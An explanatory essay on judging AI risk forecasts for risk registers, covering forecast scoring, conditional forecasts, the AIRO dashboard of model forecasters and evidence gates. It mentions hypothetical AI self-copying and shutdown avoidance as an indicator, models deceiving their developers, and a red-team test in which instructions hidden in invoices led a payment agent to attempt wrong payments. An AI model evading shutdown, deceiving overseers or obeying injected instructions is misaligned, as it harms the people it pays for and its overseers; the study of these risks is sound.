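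Self-grading has advantages. The forecasters knew what they meant, and they published their misses when many people would have stayed quiet. But they also decided what counted as a prediction, how to read the vague ones and how to weight the results. Two outsiders could repeat the work by taking the scenario as it stood on publication day and separately listing every checkable statement about 2025. They would then agree on a list, write down what would count as right or wrong for each statement, and choose a way of combining the results, all before looking up the outcomes or opening the forecasters' spreadsheet. They should also grade a simple trend line drawn from data available in April 2025, because readers can't judge a result like 65% of the predicted pace without knowing how well a cruder forecast would have done.

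Outsiders have already scored predictions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner about the arrival of advanced AI. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks claims as "wrong", "open" or "pending", so predictions that haven't come due stay on the list. The scorecard's author did not count the AI revenue forecast as correct, despite favourable headlines, because revenue was still below the essay's figure.

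### Accuracy about capability and accuracy about harm

Nearly all the AI questions in these records concern what AI systems can do or how quickly the industry grows. Anyone who uses the records to judge a risk register is assuming that forecasters who predict these things well also predict harm well.

The 2025 survey gives some reason to doubt this. Its median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. However, forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks, by 20 points. They did worse on effects outside the lab. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

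Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three risk levels. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much. The fourth question, on persuasion, was void because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

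Even these questions don't measure harm, because a company can raise a risk level as a precaution, without evidence that anyone has used its models to hurt people. The AI 2027 forecasters counted such decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that their prediction about bioweapons was on track. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger safeguards, which is a much weaker claim.

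Forecasters can also underestimate how well AI does on a test and overestimate what people achieve with it. In the laboratory trial of novices, both groups succeeded far less often than experts and superforecasters had predicted. Someone who knew only that forecasters underrate AI would have raised those predictions, making them less accurate.

Reviewers should therefore score questions about capability and questions about harm separately, and state how many of each have resolved. Most forecasters will have few or no resolved questions about harm, and nearly all of those about rare events will have resolved "no". An organisation can build a better record by forecasting smaller harms that happen often, such as monthly fraud losses or leaks of customer data. The bank's 30% forecast for deepfake fraud in 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.49 if losses reach £5 million and 0.09 if they don't. The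 bank's auditor can learn little about its judgment from one such result, but could draw up a calibration table from a few dozen entries written in the same way.

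## Checking forecasts whose outcomes are years away

By the end of March 2028, the bank's auditor will know whether criminals with cloned voices took £5 million from its customers. A forecast about a catastrophe by 2050 will take more than two decades to score fully, and if the catastrophe is unlikely, its absence will still be weak evidence of whether the forecast was right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Forecasters have tried several substitutes for the missing outcomes, but each tests something narrower than whether the forecast is right.

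### What ten quiet years would show

Imagine two forecasters who disagree about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. One says 0.3% and the other says 1.5%. If ten years pass without such an epidemic, the evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of

$$\frac{(1-0.003)^{10}}{(1-0.015)^{10}} = \frac{0.970}{0.860} \approx 1.13.$$

A reviewer who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would now lean towards the lower figure by 53% to 47%. The reviewer would need about 190 years without the event to favour that figure by ten to one.

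A single epidemic would be much more informative, provided investigators agreed that people had caused it. It would favour the higher figure by a factor of five, and it would take about 130 years without another to offset that.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same throughout the period. If AI changes the risk, years without an incident when models are weak are poor evidence about later years when models are strong.

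### Conditional forecasts

The two rates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of such an epidemic in 2028, first as a baseline and then supposing that language models had achieved certain results in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert's baseline was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with laboratory experiments. Some of the other twelve capabilities the institute described raised the estimate by a similar amount. The generalists gave similar answers.

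The condition in a conditional forecast may resolve long before the outcome does, so reviewers can check part of the forecast early. Most participants thought no model would match the top virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. Models had probably also reached a second capability, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats. A reviewer can therefore already score the forecasts of timing, which were at least five years too late, but can't directly judge from that result whether 0.3% or 1.5% was a good estimate of the risk.

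It does mean that a register can't go on citing the study for a risk of 0.3%. The baseline was an average over futures in which models reached the condition and futures in which they didn't. For any one person's answers,

$$0.3\% = P(C)\times 1.5\% + \big(1-P(C)\big)\times r,$$

where $C$ is the condition and $r$ the risk without it. Since $r$ can't be negative, anyone who gave both figures must have thought the condition at most 20% likely. If they thought it 10% likely, half of their 0.3% came from futures in which models reached the condition. (The medians of a group don't have to fit this equation exactly, because different people may supply each median.)

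Replacing 0.3% with 1.5% could overstate the risk, because the experts may have taken the condition to mean more than a test score. They expected this result after 2030, so when they imagined it happening in early 2026, they may have pictured AI advancing rapidly in every way that matters to a bioweapon. If the test was simply easier for a language model than they thought, 1.5% is too high. The experts also answered before the laboratory trial of novices, which partially tested one step in the causal chain and found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

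A met condition should therefore trigger a new estimate. Until the owner has one, the entry should show both numbers and say what has changed:

> A panel of 46 experts gave a median estimate of 1.5% for the annual risk in 2028 if a model matches top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A model did so in April 2025, so the panel's 0.3% baseline no longer applies. The panel has not given a new estimate since then, including after the 2026 laboratory trial. A new estimate is due within three months.

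The owner also shouldn't add up the effects of several conditions, because the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% for one capability and a similar increase for another may largely reflect the same danger.

The study's median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their most advanced models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to get round their safeguards, and if the law also required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% applies only to the influenza scenario, so it can't serve as a register's treated risk for the virology-test scenario.

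Conditional forecasts can also mislead readers who take them as estimates of a policy's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, illustrate this with mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments impose mandates when deaths are rising. Similarly, a forecaster might expect governments to require DNA screening only after a near miss, and so give a higher risk with screening than without it. Karger and colleagues propose asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged at first. A register owner who wants to know what a treatment achieves should word the question that way.

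### Early indicators

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change people's minds about the distant outcome. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

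The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone on the other side. Both had to summarise the other's view, then suggest questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their own forecast for 2100. The calls and an online forum produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and gave the most promising four about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely the catastrophe would be after a "yes". From those two answers and the participant's overall forecast, the researchers calculated how likely the catastrophe would be after a "no".

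By the end of the project, the sceptics' median forecast had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how policymakers were responding to AI rather than to the discussions. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

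The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, while years of progress without these abilities appearing would reassure the concerned group. For the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

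Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the figure is so small. Events before 2030 may reveal little about the following seventy years, and the participants may have missed better questions. A sceptic at 0.1% also can't consistently expect to become much more worried. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance that she would end up above 1%, her forecast would already have to be above 0.1%. The two sides may also picture different events when they imagine a question resolving "yes". If the question is whether an AI system will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic imagines something that only technically fits the wording. Reviewers can at least reduce this last problem by defining the indicator as precisely as any other entry.

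Mathematically, two forecasters can expect the answer to a short-term question to bring their long-term forecasts closer on average only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the long-term risk at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and both see a 20% chance that METR will find these abilities. If METR finds them, the forecasts rise to 45% and 0.4%, and the gap widens to 44.6 points. If it doesn't, they fall to 20% and 0.025%, and the gap narrows to about 20 points. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average gap is 24.9 points, the same as at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the earlier tournament often agreed about short-term AI developments, so there was little such disagreement to use.

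This makes early indicators a poor way to settle an argument, but they can still be useful in a register. In the example, a finding by METR would quadruple the sceptic's estimate. That might be enough to change a decision, even though it would leave the two people further apart. The owner should write down in advance what the entry's probability will be after each answer. The current probability must lie between the two figures. An owner who says that a "yes" would raise the probability and a "no" would leave it unchanged has made an arithmetic mistake.

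Owners should also look for indicators that bear on harm instead of picking the most familiar ones. Neither group learned much from questions about near-term economic effects or progress in many AI capabilities. The concerned group learned most from questions about research on making AI safe, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A register that tracks only one of these sets will not persuade readers who share the other group's views.

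Most of the questions will resolve in 2030. In a forum post about the project, the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group about 2100 if it turns out to be right about AI in 2030. The tournament gives little reason for such trust, since it found no clear link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe.

### Reciprocal scoring

One highly informative question for each group in the collaboration was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. *Reciprocal scoring* goes further and scores forecasters against other people's opinions. Karger and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Predictions with a smaller squared distance from that median earn a larger prize. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts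 are in, even if the question is about the next century.

The formula doesn't depend on the truth, so it isn't obvious why people would try to find it. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

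Karger and colleagues show how this could fail. In their example, three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. No forecaster gains by changing alone, so all three outcomes are stable. The first two stop being stable if the forecasters know that one of them always works hard, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer.

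Two studies support reciprocal scoring. In the first, forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate on questions with known outcomes as those under an ordinary proper scoring rule. Both groups beat a third that had no incentive to be accurate. In the second, two groups of superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and their estimates agreed closely. Karger and colleagues say the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. The first study is the stronger evidence because it compared forecasts with outcomes, but this meant it couldn't include questions without known outcomes, which the method is meant for.

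Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, objects that reciprocal scoring resembles a Keynesian beauty contest and doesn't reward people for predicting reality directly. Keynes imagined a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that most other readers choose, rather than the ones they prefer themselves. Karger and colleagues cite the same thought experiment as a forerunner of their method, but argue that forecasters with good records have no reason to expect bias from one another, so predicting the other group's forecasts amounts to predicting the truth.

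That reply isn't persuasive for AI catastrophe, though it is for questions on which hard work leads most people to similar answers. After weeks of work, the two sides in the adversarial collaboration were still at 0.12% and 20%. A concerned forecaster who believes 20% but expects the other group to consist of sceptics would earn the most by answering 0.12%. Mixing sceptics and concerned forecasters within each group doesn't help much, because the median of an evenly split group could land almost anywhere between 0.12% and 20%, depending on one or two people near the middle.

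Private information causes another problem, because a forecaster who has read something the other group hasn't seen will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues propose using large groups. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure article but not for a developer's confidential test results, which nobody in the other group can find by searching. Some of the best evidence on AI risk is confidential in this way.

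A reviewer can treat a reciprocal score as evidence that forecasters took a question seriously and knew what other skilled people would say. Close agreement between the groups isn't further evidence that their shared answer is true, especially if both groups read the same papers.

### The AIRO dashboard

Good forecasters are expensive, and panels usually meet only a few times. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophes. The system runs every week, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources.

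According to the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each family. The index combines many benchmarks into one number. At launch, the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the median of their four forecasts.

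The table compares the models' forecasts from 10 September with the median forecast of experts on the LEAP panel, who answered a similar question in May and June. Both questions concern an AI-caused catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
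| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, median of four models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100, the models' figures are higher than even the experts' figures for rapid progress. The models must therefore assign more risk to a given level of progress, or to what happens after 2030, because a higher probability of rapid progress by 2030 could not explain the gap alone. The models also give a higher probability of catastrophe from any cause by 2050, at 8.5% compared with the LEAP experts' 4.2%.

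The four models' forecasts for 2050 had a median of 6% but varied widely, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5's forecast was lower than even the human experts'.

With only four models, the median also depends heavily on which ones qualify. If a new model with the same forecast as Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%, although the risk had not changed. The set of models will change whenever developers release better ones. Anyone tracking the dashboard should therefore compare each model with its own earlier forecasts before drawing conclusions from a change in the median.

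AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks assuming higher or lower scores. If the score reaches the level that a model gives a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, which would raise a forecast of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

No outcome can validate these forecasts yet. AIRO's forecast for the first twelve months is 0.01%, and a year without the event would be only 1.0009 times as likely under that forecast as under one of 0.1%. The launch post therefore first cites AI systems' results on ForecastBench as a reason to trust the forecasts. Before relying on the dashboard, a reviewer should check its white paper for other kinds of test, such as measuring how much the forecasts change when the institute rewords a question, repeats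 a run, or stops the models from reading published estimates of the same risk.

### How far short-run skill carries over

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, built by Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms. ForecastBench's other questions come from data series such as share prices, and AI systems had already matched superforecasters on those in May.

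"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", as the laboratory trial of novices showed. The test measures how surprising the results would be if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to rule out equal skill, but the xAI and Google DeepMind systems could also be somewhat worse. The institute adds that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. It plans a new round this autumn.

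Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied with *Not So Fast*. It says that the superforecasters in the 2024 round hardly updated their answers and worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better. It also complains that sports databases or climate records can settle some of the questions taken from forecasting platforms. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, whereas Good Judgment's clients ask about poorly documented risks.

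The most important objection for catastrophe forecasts is that good scores may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The copier line* found that by 11 August 2026, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they were given and none had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the number of comparisons. This applies to the superforecasters' median as well as to the AI systems. Staying close to a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but nobody has a well-tested price for a catastrophe in 2050, so the closest substitute a model can find is other people's guesses.

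The parity result also comes from particular systems. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models, while AIRO's four models do their own research in a different set-up. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimated in 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so AIRO's models may be close to superforecasters without having matched them.

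Even full parity on short questions would leave three gaps between the test and the dashboard:

- *Conditional questions.* Astral Codex Ten reports, after talking to people at the institute, that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The people it spoke to expected gradual improvement, and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. AIRO's factor of 1.42 therefore deserves less trust than its unconditional forecasts.
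- *Questions about AI.* Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Telling a model to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress doesn't fix this, according to the same experts, because it only raises its estimates on everything to do with AI without working out what would follow.
- *Distant questions.* Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill covers questions resolving within two years. They cite one study of human experts over 25 years, which found that on some kinds of question the experts still beat a simple extrapolation from past frequencies, but with much lower accuracy than over two years. There is no such study for AI systems.

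Researchers could narrow some of these gaps without waiting for 2050. The institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times, so they can see what the decision caused as well as what tended to accompany it. Another proposal is to remove all knowledge of recent decades from a model and ask it to forecast them. That would test long-range skill directly if no trace of the answers remained. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against relying on claims of parity based on tests of past questions, because information often leaks into those tests.

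### AI systems judging the risk from AI

A model's answer about AI risk may repeat what people have written on the subject. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers, without web access, for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The question set no deadline. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% when 1,321 AI researchers answered the same survey question.

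Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent and probably reflect an average of human writing, shaped by how developers train models to behave. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. An average of many conflicting opinions varies much less than the opinions do, so the narrow range of answers should not be taken as a sign that the models have information the researchers lack.

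A standard formula shows how little the number of models matters if they share their errors. When the errors of any two of $n$ forecasters have correlation $\rho$, the average of their forecasts is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, which is only an illustration, AIRO's four models would be worth 1.18 independent forecasters and Kauk's 241 models would be worth 1.25. AIRO's models come from just two developers, so high correlation is plausible, although the fivefold range in their forecasts for 2050 shows that they don't all copy the same number.

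AIRO could make the problem worse because its models search the web. They can find the LEAP experts' estimates and may soon find reports of AIRO's own forecasts. If experts then consult AIRO's dashboard before they answer the next survey, each source will seem to confirm the other. The reviewer should trace the sources a model cites like any other citations, and count a forecast that relies on the LEAP survey as part of the LEAP evidence.

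Using AI models to forecast AI risk also creates an unusual conflict of interest. AIRO's questions include the risk of misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A developer's training could unintentionally make its models more reassuring or more alarming on this subject. And if a model were deceiving its developers, its forecast would be worthless as a warning. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might mean that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately, but it could equally reflect differences in training data or methods. Kauk proposes withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer changes.

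### Using the models' forecasts anyway

Most of these criticisms also apply to human forecasters. The LEAP experts have no track record of forecasting catastrophes either, they have read one another's estimates, and some of them work in the field they are judging. If a register already cites a human panel, it is fair to judge the models by whether their forecasts add anything to the panel's.

A person who has to estimate twenty kinds of harm at six dates will get tired and start guessing, but a model can answer all 120 questions every week. The reviewer can then check the answers against one another. In AIRO's figures, for example, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.01% for the first twelve months and 0.46% for the following three years or so. That is about 0.14% a year, or fourteen times the first year's rate. The increase may be right, but it implies that something will change after 2027,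 and the reviewer can look for the reason in the models' written explanations.

Models are also useful for rehearsing questions before an expert panel meets, as the simulated panels were, and for alerting an entry's owner to news. A jump in the forecast may come from a fact the owner hasn't heard about, or it may be noise. In Kauk's study, the reliability of a single answer was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for the average of five runs. An owner who sees a jump should rerun the question several times with the same model and wording.

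If the change persists, somebody should check the sources the model cited. If they contain a new trial or a documented attack, the owner can grade that evidence and use it to revise the entry. If they contain only another forecast, the entry should stay as it is. In either case, the register can list the model's number beside the experts', with the model's name, the date and the exact question, but shouldn't average the two.

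## Deciding which claims to publish, weaken or withhold

By this stage, the owner of an entry has a grade for the evidence and perhaps a tested model or a panel's estimates, but often no number that anyone would defend with confidence. The owner still has to decide how much to claim in print. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) recommends stating the narrowest claim that the evidence supports. The paper is about tests of AI products, but the rule suits risk registers too, because an owner can weaken a claim about likelihood in steps without dropping it.

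### From one probability to no entry

Suppose a company plans to let an AI agent pay its suppliers' invoices. One risk is that a criminal hides instructions in an invoice and the agent follows them. The table lists possible claims about this risk, from strongest to weakest.

| Form | Example | Use it when |
|---|---|---|
| Point probability | "4% in the first year" | Past frequencies, or forecasters with a good record on similar questions, support the figure, and a second method gives nearly the same one |
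| Range | "2–9%" | Someone can say what would have to be true at each end, and how sure they are that the answer lies between |
| Order of magnitude | "Nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000" | Different methods give the same power of ten, but nobody can defend exact ends |
| Direction only | "More likely if nobody approves payments" | A fair comparison shows which way the risk moves, but not how far |
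| Hazard, no likelihood | "This can happen" | A documented case or convincing test shows that it can happen, but nothing shows how often |
| Nothing | No entry | No source supports even the hazard |

A very wide range can be less informative than an order of magnitude, so the ranking of the first few rows is only approximate.

The company's draft register puts the chance of at least one such payment in the first year at 4%, based on thin evidence. In June 2026, testers wrote 200 invoices containing hidden instructions, using the tricks they thought most likely to work. The agent tried to pay the wrong account six times, and the staff who checked its payments stopped five of those attempts. Three security colleagues who had seen these results then guessed 1%, 4% and 30%, and the register used the median.

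The point probability fails its test because the colleagues have no record on such questions and all started from the same experiment. A range of 1% to 30% also fails, because its ends are the lowest and highest of three guesses. To estimate even the order of magnitude, the company would need to know how many malicious invoices it receives. If 3% of them succeed, the chance of a wrong payment in a year is 3% with one malicious invoice and $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%, with a hundred. The 3% is doubtful too, because the testers were trying to find failures. Palia and colleagues warn that such tests show a failure is possible but not how common it is.

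The direction is better supported, since staff stopped most of the wrong payments. The final entry reads:

> Hidden instructions in an invoice can make the payment agent send money to the wrong account. In June 2026, the agent attempted such payments for 6 of 200 invoices that testers had designed to cause them. Staff stopped five of the six, so removing staff approval would raise the risk. The likelihood has not been assessed because nobody knows how many such invoices the company receives. The security team will estimate this number from a sample of last year's invoices by 31 January 2027. Until then, every payment will need staff approval.

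Owners should also consider which form of a claim readers will remember. *Dissolving AI Risk* mainly argues that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several powers of ten, and its author preferred a diagram showing that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Anyone looking for a single number will still find the essay's headline figure of 1.6% first. An owner who believes only the range should leave single figures out of the register.

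### Why a missing number needs a label

The company withheld the 4% figure but kept the hazard in the register, because the two claims need different evidence. Deleting the whole row would also have removed the hazard's owner, its treatment and the promise to find out more. In a more extreme example from Palia and colleagues, a model provides usable help with building a chemical weapon on one occasion. One verified case may be enough to justify restricting the model, and a failure rate would add little to that decision. The reverse mistake is to trust a guessed number because the hazard is well documented.

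The likelihood cell must then say "not assessed". People reading down a column of scores tend to take an empty cell to mean nothing to worry about. An empty cell also distorts the ranking, because an Excel formula that multiplies it by a severity of 5 returns 0, and the entry drops to the bottom. If the cell says "not assessed", the same formula returns an error that somebody has to deal with. Some functions still treat text as zero, including SUMPRODUCT, which people often use for totals, so a reviewer should put the label in a test row and check the totals.

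Giving an unassessed risk a middling likelihood score is no better. On the likelihood scale in the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a 3 means a probability of 20–50%, which is a strong claim to make by default. It is safer to list unassessed risks separately, in order of severity, and to note beside each whether nobody has tried to estimate its likelihood or somebody tried and found the evidence insufficient.

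### When a range settles the decision

Whether a range is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a treatment costs $1 million and would prevent a $500 million loss. It pays for itself if the probability $p$ of the loss satisfies

$$p \times \$500\text{ million} > \$1\text{ million}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \tfrac{1}{500} = 0.2\%.$$

If the evidence supports a range of 1% to 5%, the treatment is worth between $5 million and $25 million, so the company should buy it and doesn't need a point estimate to decide. Mukundan and colleagues propose asking, whenever the evidence gives only a range, whether the action is justified throughout it. Here the range could even be somewhat wrong, because the risk would have to be below 0.2% to change the answer. The same range would not settle whether to buy a $15 million treatment, which is worth buying only if the risk is above 3%.

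A range of 0.01% to 5% is too wide to decide even the $1 million purchase, since the treatment could be worth anything from $50,000 to $25 million. Replacing the range with its midpoint would hide that uncertainty. The ordinary midpoint, about 2.5%, makes the purchase look clearly worthwhile, while the midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, 0.22%, is almost exactly the break-even point.

The company can now work out which evidence is worth paying for. Suppose the range is wide because nobody knows whether attackers can get past an existing control. The risk is 5% if they can and 0.01% if they can't. The owner thinks there is a 10% chance that they can, which gives an average risk of 0.51%, so on present evidence the company should buy the treatment. A perfect test would have a 90% chance of showing that attackers can't get past the control. The company would then skip the treatment, saving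 $1 million and accepting an expected loss of $50,000, so the test is worth $0.9 \times \$950{,}000$, or $855,000.

This is the *expected value of perfect information*. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) treats it only as an upper bound on what a study is worth, and values the specific experiment separately. The experiment can be worth much less than the upper bound. Suppose the planned test gets past a weak control 80% of the time and never reports a weakness that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the estimated risk falls to 0.12%. The company would then skip the treatment, which makes the test worth $375,000. A cheaper test that gets past a weak control only half the time would leave the estimate at 0.27% after a clean result. The company would buy the treatment whatever this test found, so the test is worth nothing for this decision. The same is true of a study of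 whether the top of the range is 5% or 8%.

These calculations assume that the treatment always works and that the company can absorb the loss. If the treatment works only 40% of the time, it is worth its cost only when the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. A company that would go bankrupt from a $500 million loss might reasonably pay for protection even when the probability is below 0.2%.

### Rules that withhold a claim automatically

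A register owner under pressure to fill in entries may judge thin evidence too leniently. An *evidence gate* is a rule written beforehand that blocks a claim unless specified evidence is present. Several recent preprints propose such rules for AI products, software and research papers, and register owners could adapt them.

Srivastava's gate covers decisions to expand the use of an AI system. If the required evidence is missing, or comes from a narrower use than the proposed one, the result is "INSUFFICIENT" and the system stays in its pilot. He illustrates this with invented figures for a system that handles refunds. One action in a hundred is unsafe, each unsafe action that gets through costs $200, and the company accepts losses of up to $300,000 a year. At 300 cases a day, the expected loss is $219,000 even with no safeguard. At 1,644 cases a day it is $1.2 million, so a safeguard would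 have to stop 75% of the unsafe actions. The company's reviewers catch 85% of the unsafe actions they look at but can check only 600 cases a day, so they would stop about 31%. The success of the pilot therefore doesn't support the expansion. Under the gate, a safeguard also counts only for the lower end of what live tests have shown, even if its designers expect more. The thresholds are prototypes that nobody has tested in the field.

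Other gates control the label a claim receives. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system for reviewing research papers in which a claim counts as "supported" only if enough of the applicable checks find sufficient evidence. With four applicable checks, the lenient setting requires one, the moderate setting three and the strict setting all four. If no check applies, the claim stays "unverified". In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the system may use weaker methods only after recording why stronger ones were unavailable, and it can then label the claim "SUPPORTED" but never "VERIFIED". *RAGWarrant* (2026) limits the claims that each class of evidence can support. For instance, monitored use of a product can never support a claim of general safety.

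Tiltack and colleagues require a claim to meet six obligations before publication, and a good result on one can't make up for failing another. They also block publication if nobody can verify that the claim meets an obligation. They say the main limit of their protocol is that it doesn't establish whether a claim is true and leaves others to assess likelihood and impact.

A gate can check that evidence is present without checking that it is sound. The register sentence about AI and virologists, with its three citations, would have passed any rule that required only sources. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, measured how badly such a gate can fail. They ran 900 AI-written answers, 302 of which contained statements that human annotators had marked as unsupported, through the checker of a working publication system. This checker assessed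 several things at once, including whether the answer met the request. They compared it with a simpler check, run on the same language model, that assessed only whether the evidence supported every factual statement.

| Rule | Answers published | Unsupported share of those published | Supported answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 900 | 33.6% | 100% |
| Working system's checker | 860 | 33.8% | 95.2% |
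| Simpler check | 441 | 9.3% | 66.9% |

The system's checker passed 291 of the 302 unsupported answers, so it gave readers almost no protection. The simpler check passed only 41 of them but also blocked a third of the good answers. Neither result shows how such a check would perform on risk entries, which are harder to judge than answers with the evidence attached. But anyone who relies on one should measure both how often it passes unsupported claims and how often it blocks good ones.

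*Beyond fabrication* (2026), which tests a checker for numbers in AI-written papers, defines three measures. Precision is the share of passed claims that are traceable to evidence, recall is the share of traceable claims that pass, and coverage is the share of all claims that pass. A reviewer can estimate them for a register by having two people grade a sample of entries by hand, including some that the gate blocked.

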